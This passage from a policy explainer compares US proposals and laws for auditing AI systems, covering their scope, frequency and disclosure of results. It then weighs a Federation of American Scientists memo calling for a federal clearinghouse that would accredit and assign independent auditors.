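| NTIA's registry (suggestion, 2024) | AI systems in any sector | None | Yes, run by the government | "Disclosable" audits, with no test of what qualifies |
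| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier models from large developers | Twice a year | Reports go to CAISI | None mentioned by DLA Piper |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, not passed) | Frontier models from large developers | Yearly, plus IVO assessments every six months for the largest | IVO reports go to the Commerce Department | Redacted reports on company websites |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed) | Frontier models from major developers | Yearly | None mentioned by Transparency Coalition | Some publication required |
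| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | AI systems and models generally | None apparent | Auditors, not audits | No publication of results mentioned by Transparency Coalition |

California comes closest to NTIA's proposal in the range of systems it covers, while the FRONTIER Act comes closest in what it would make public. The measures that require audits don't cover most of the systems that people encounter at work, in hospitals or when they apply for a loan.

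### A clearinghouse for auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would still choose and pay their own auditors, but they couldn't make the payment depend on the result. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would choose the auditors instead. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign an auditor to each audit, so that a firm couldn't win business by being lenient. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

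The memo would leave the auditing itself to private firms, partly out of concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. The same concern would apply to a government-run registry, since officials under political pressure might decide which audits counted as disclosable. The opt-in is also a weakness, because a company that expected a bad result could stay out.

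The memo's four recommendations do not include publishing audit results, so a clearinghouse could follow all of them without making any results public. The memo opens by comparing AI audits to crash tests, and the government publishes its crash-test ratings so that people can check them before buying a car.
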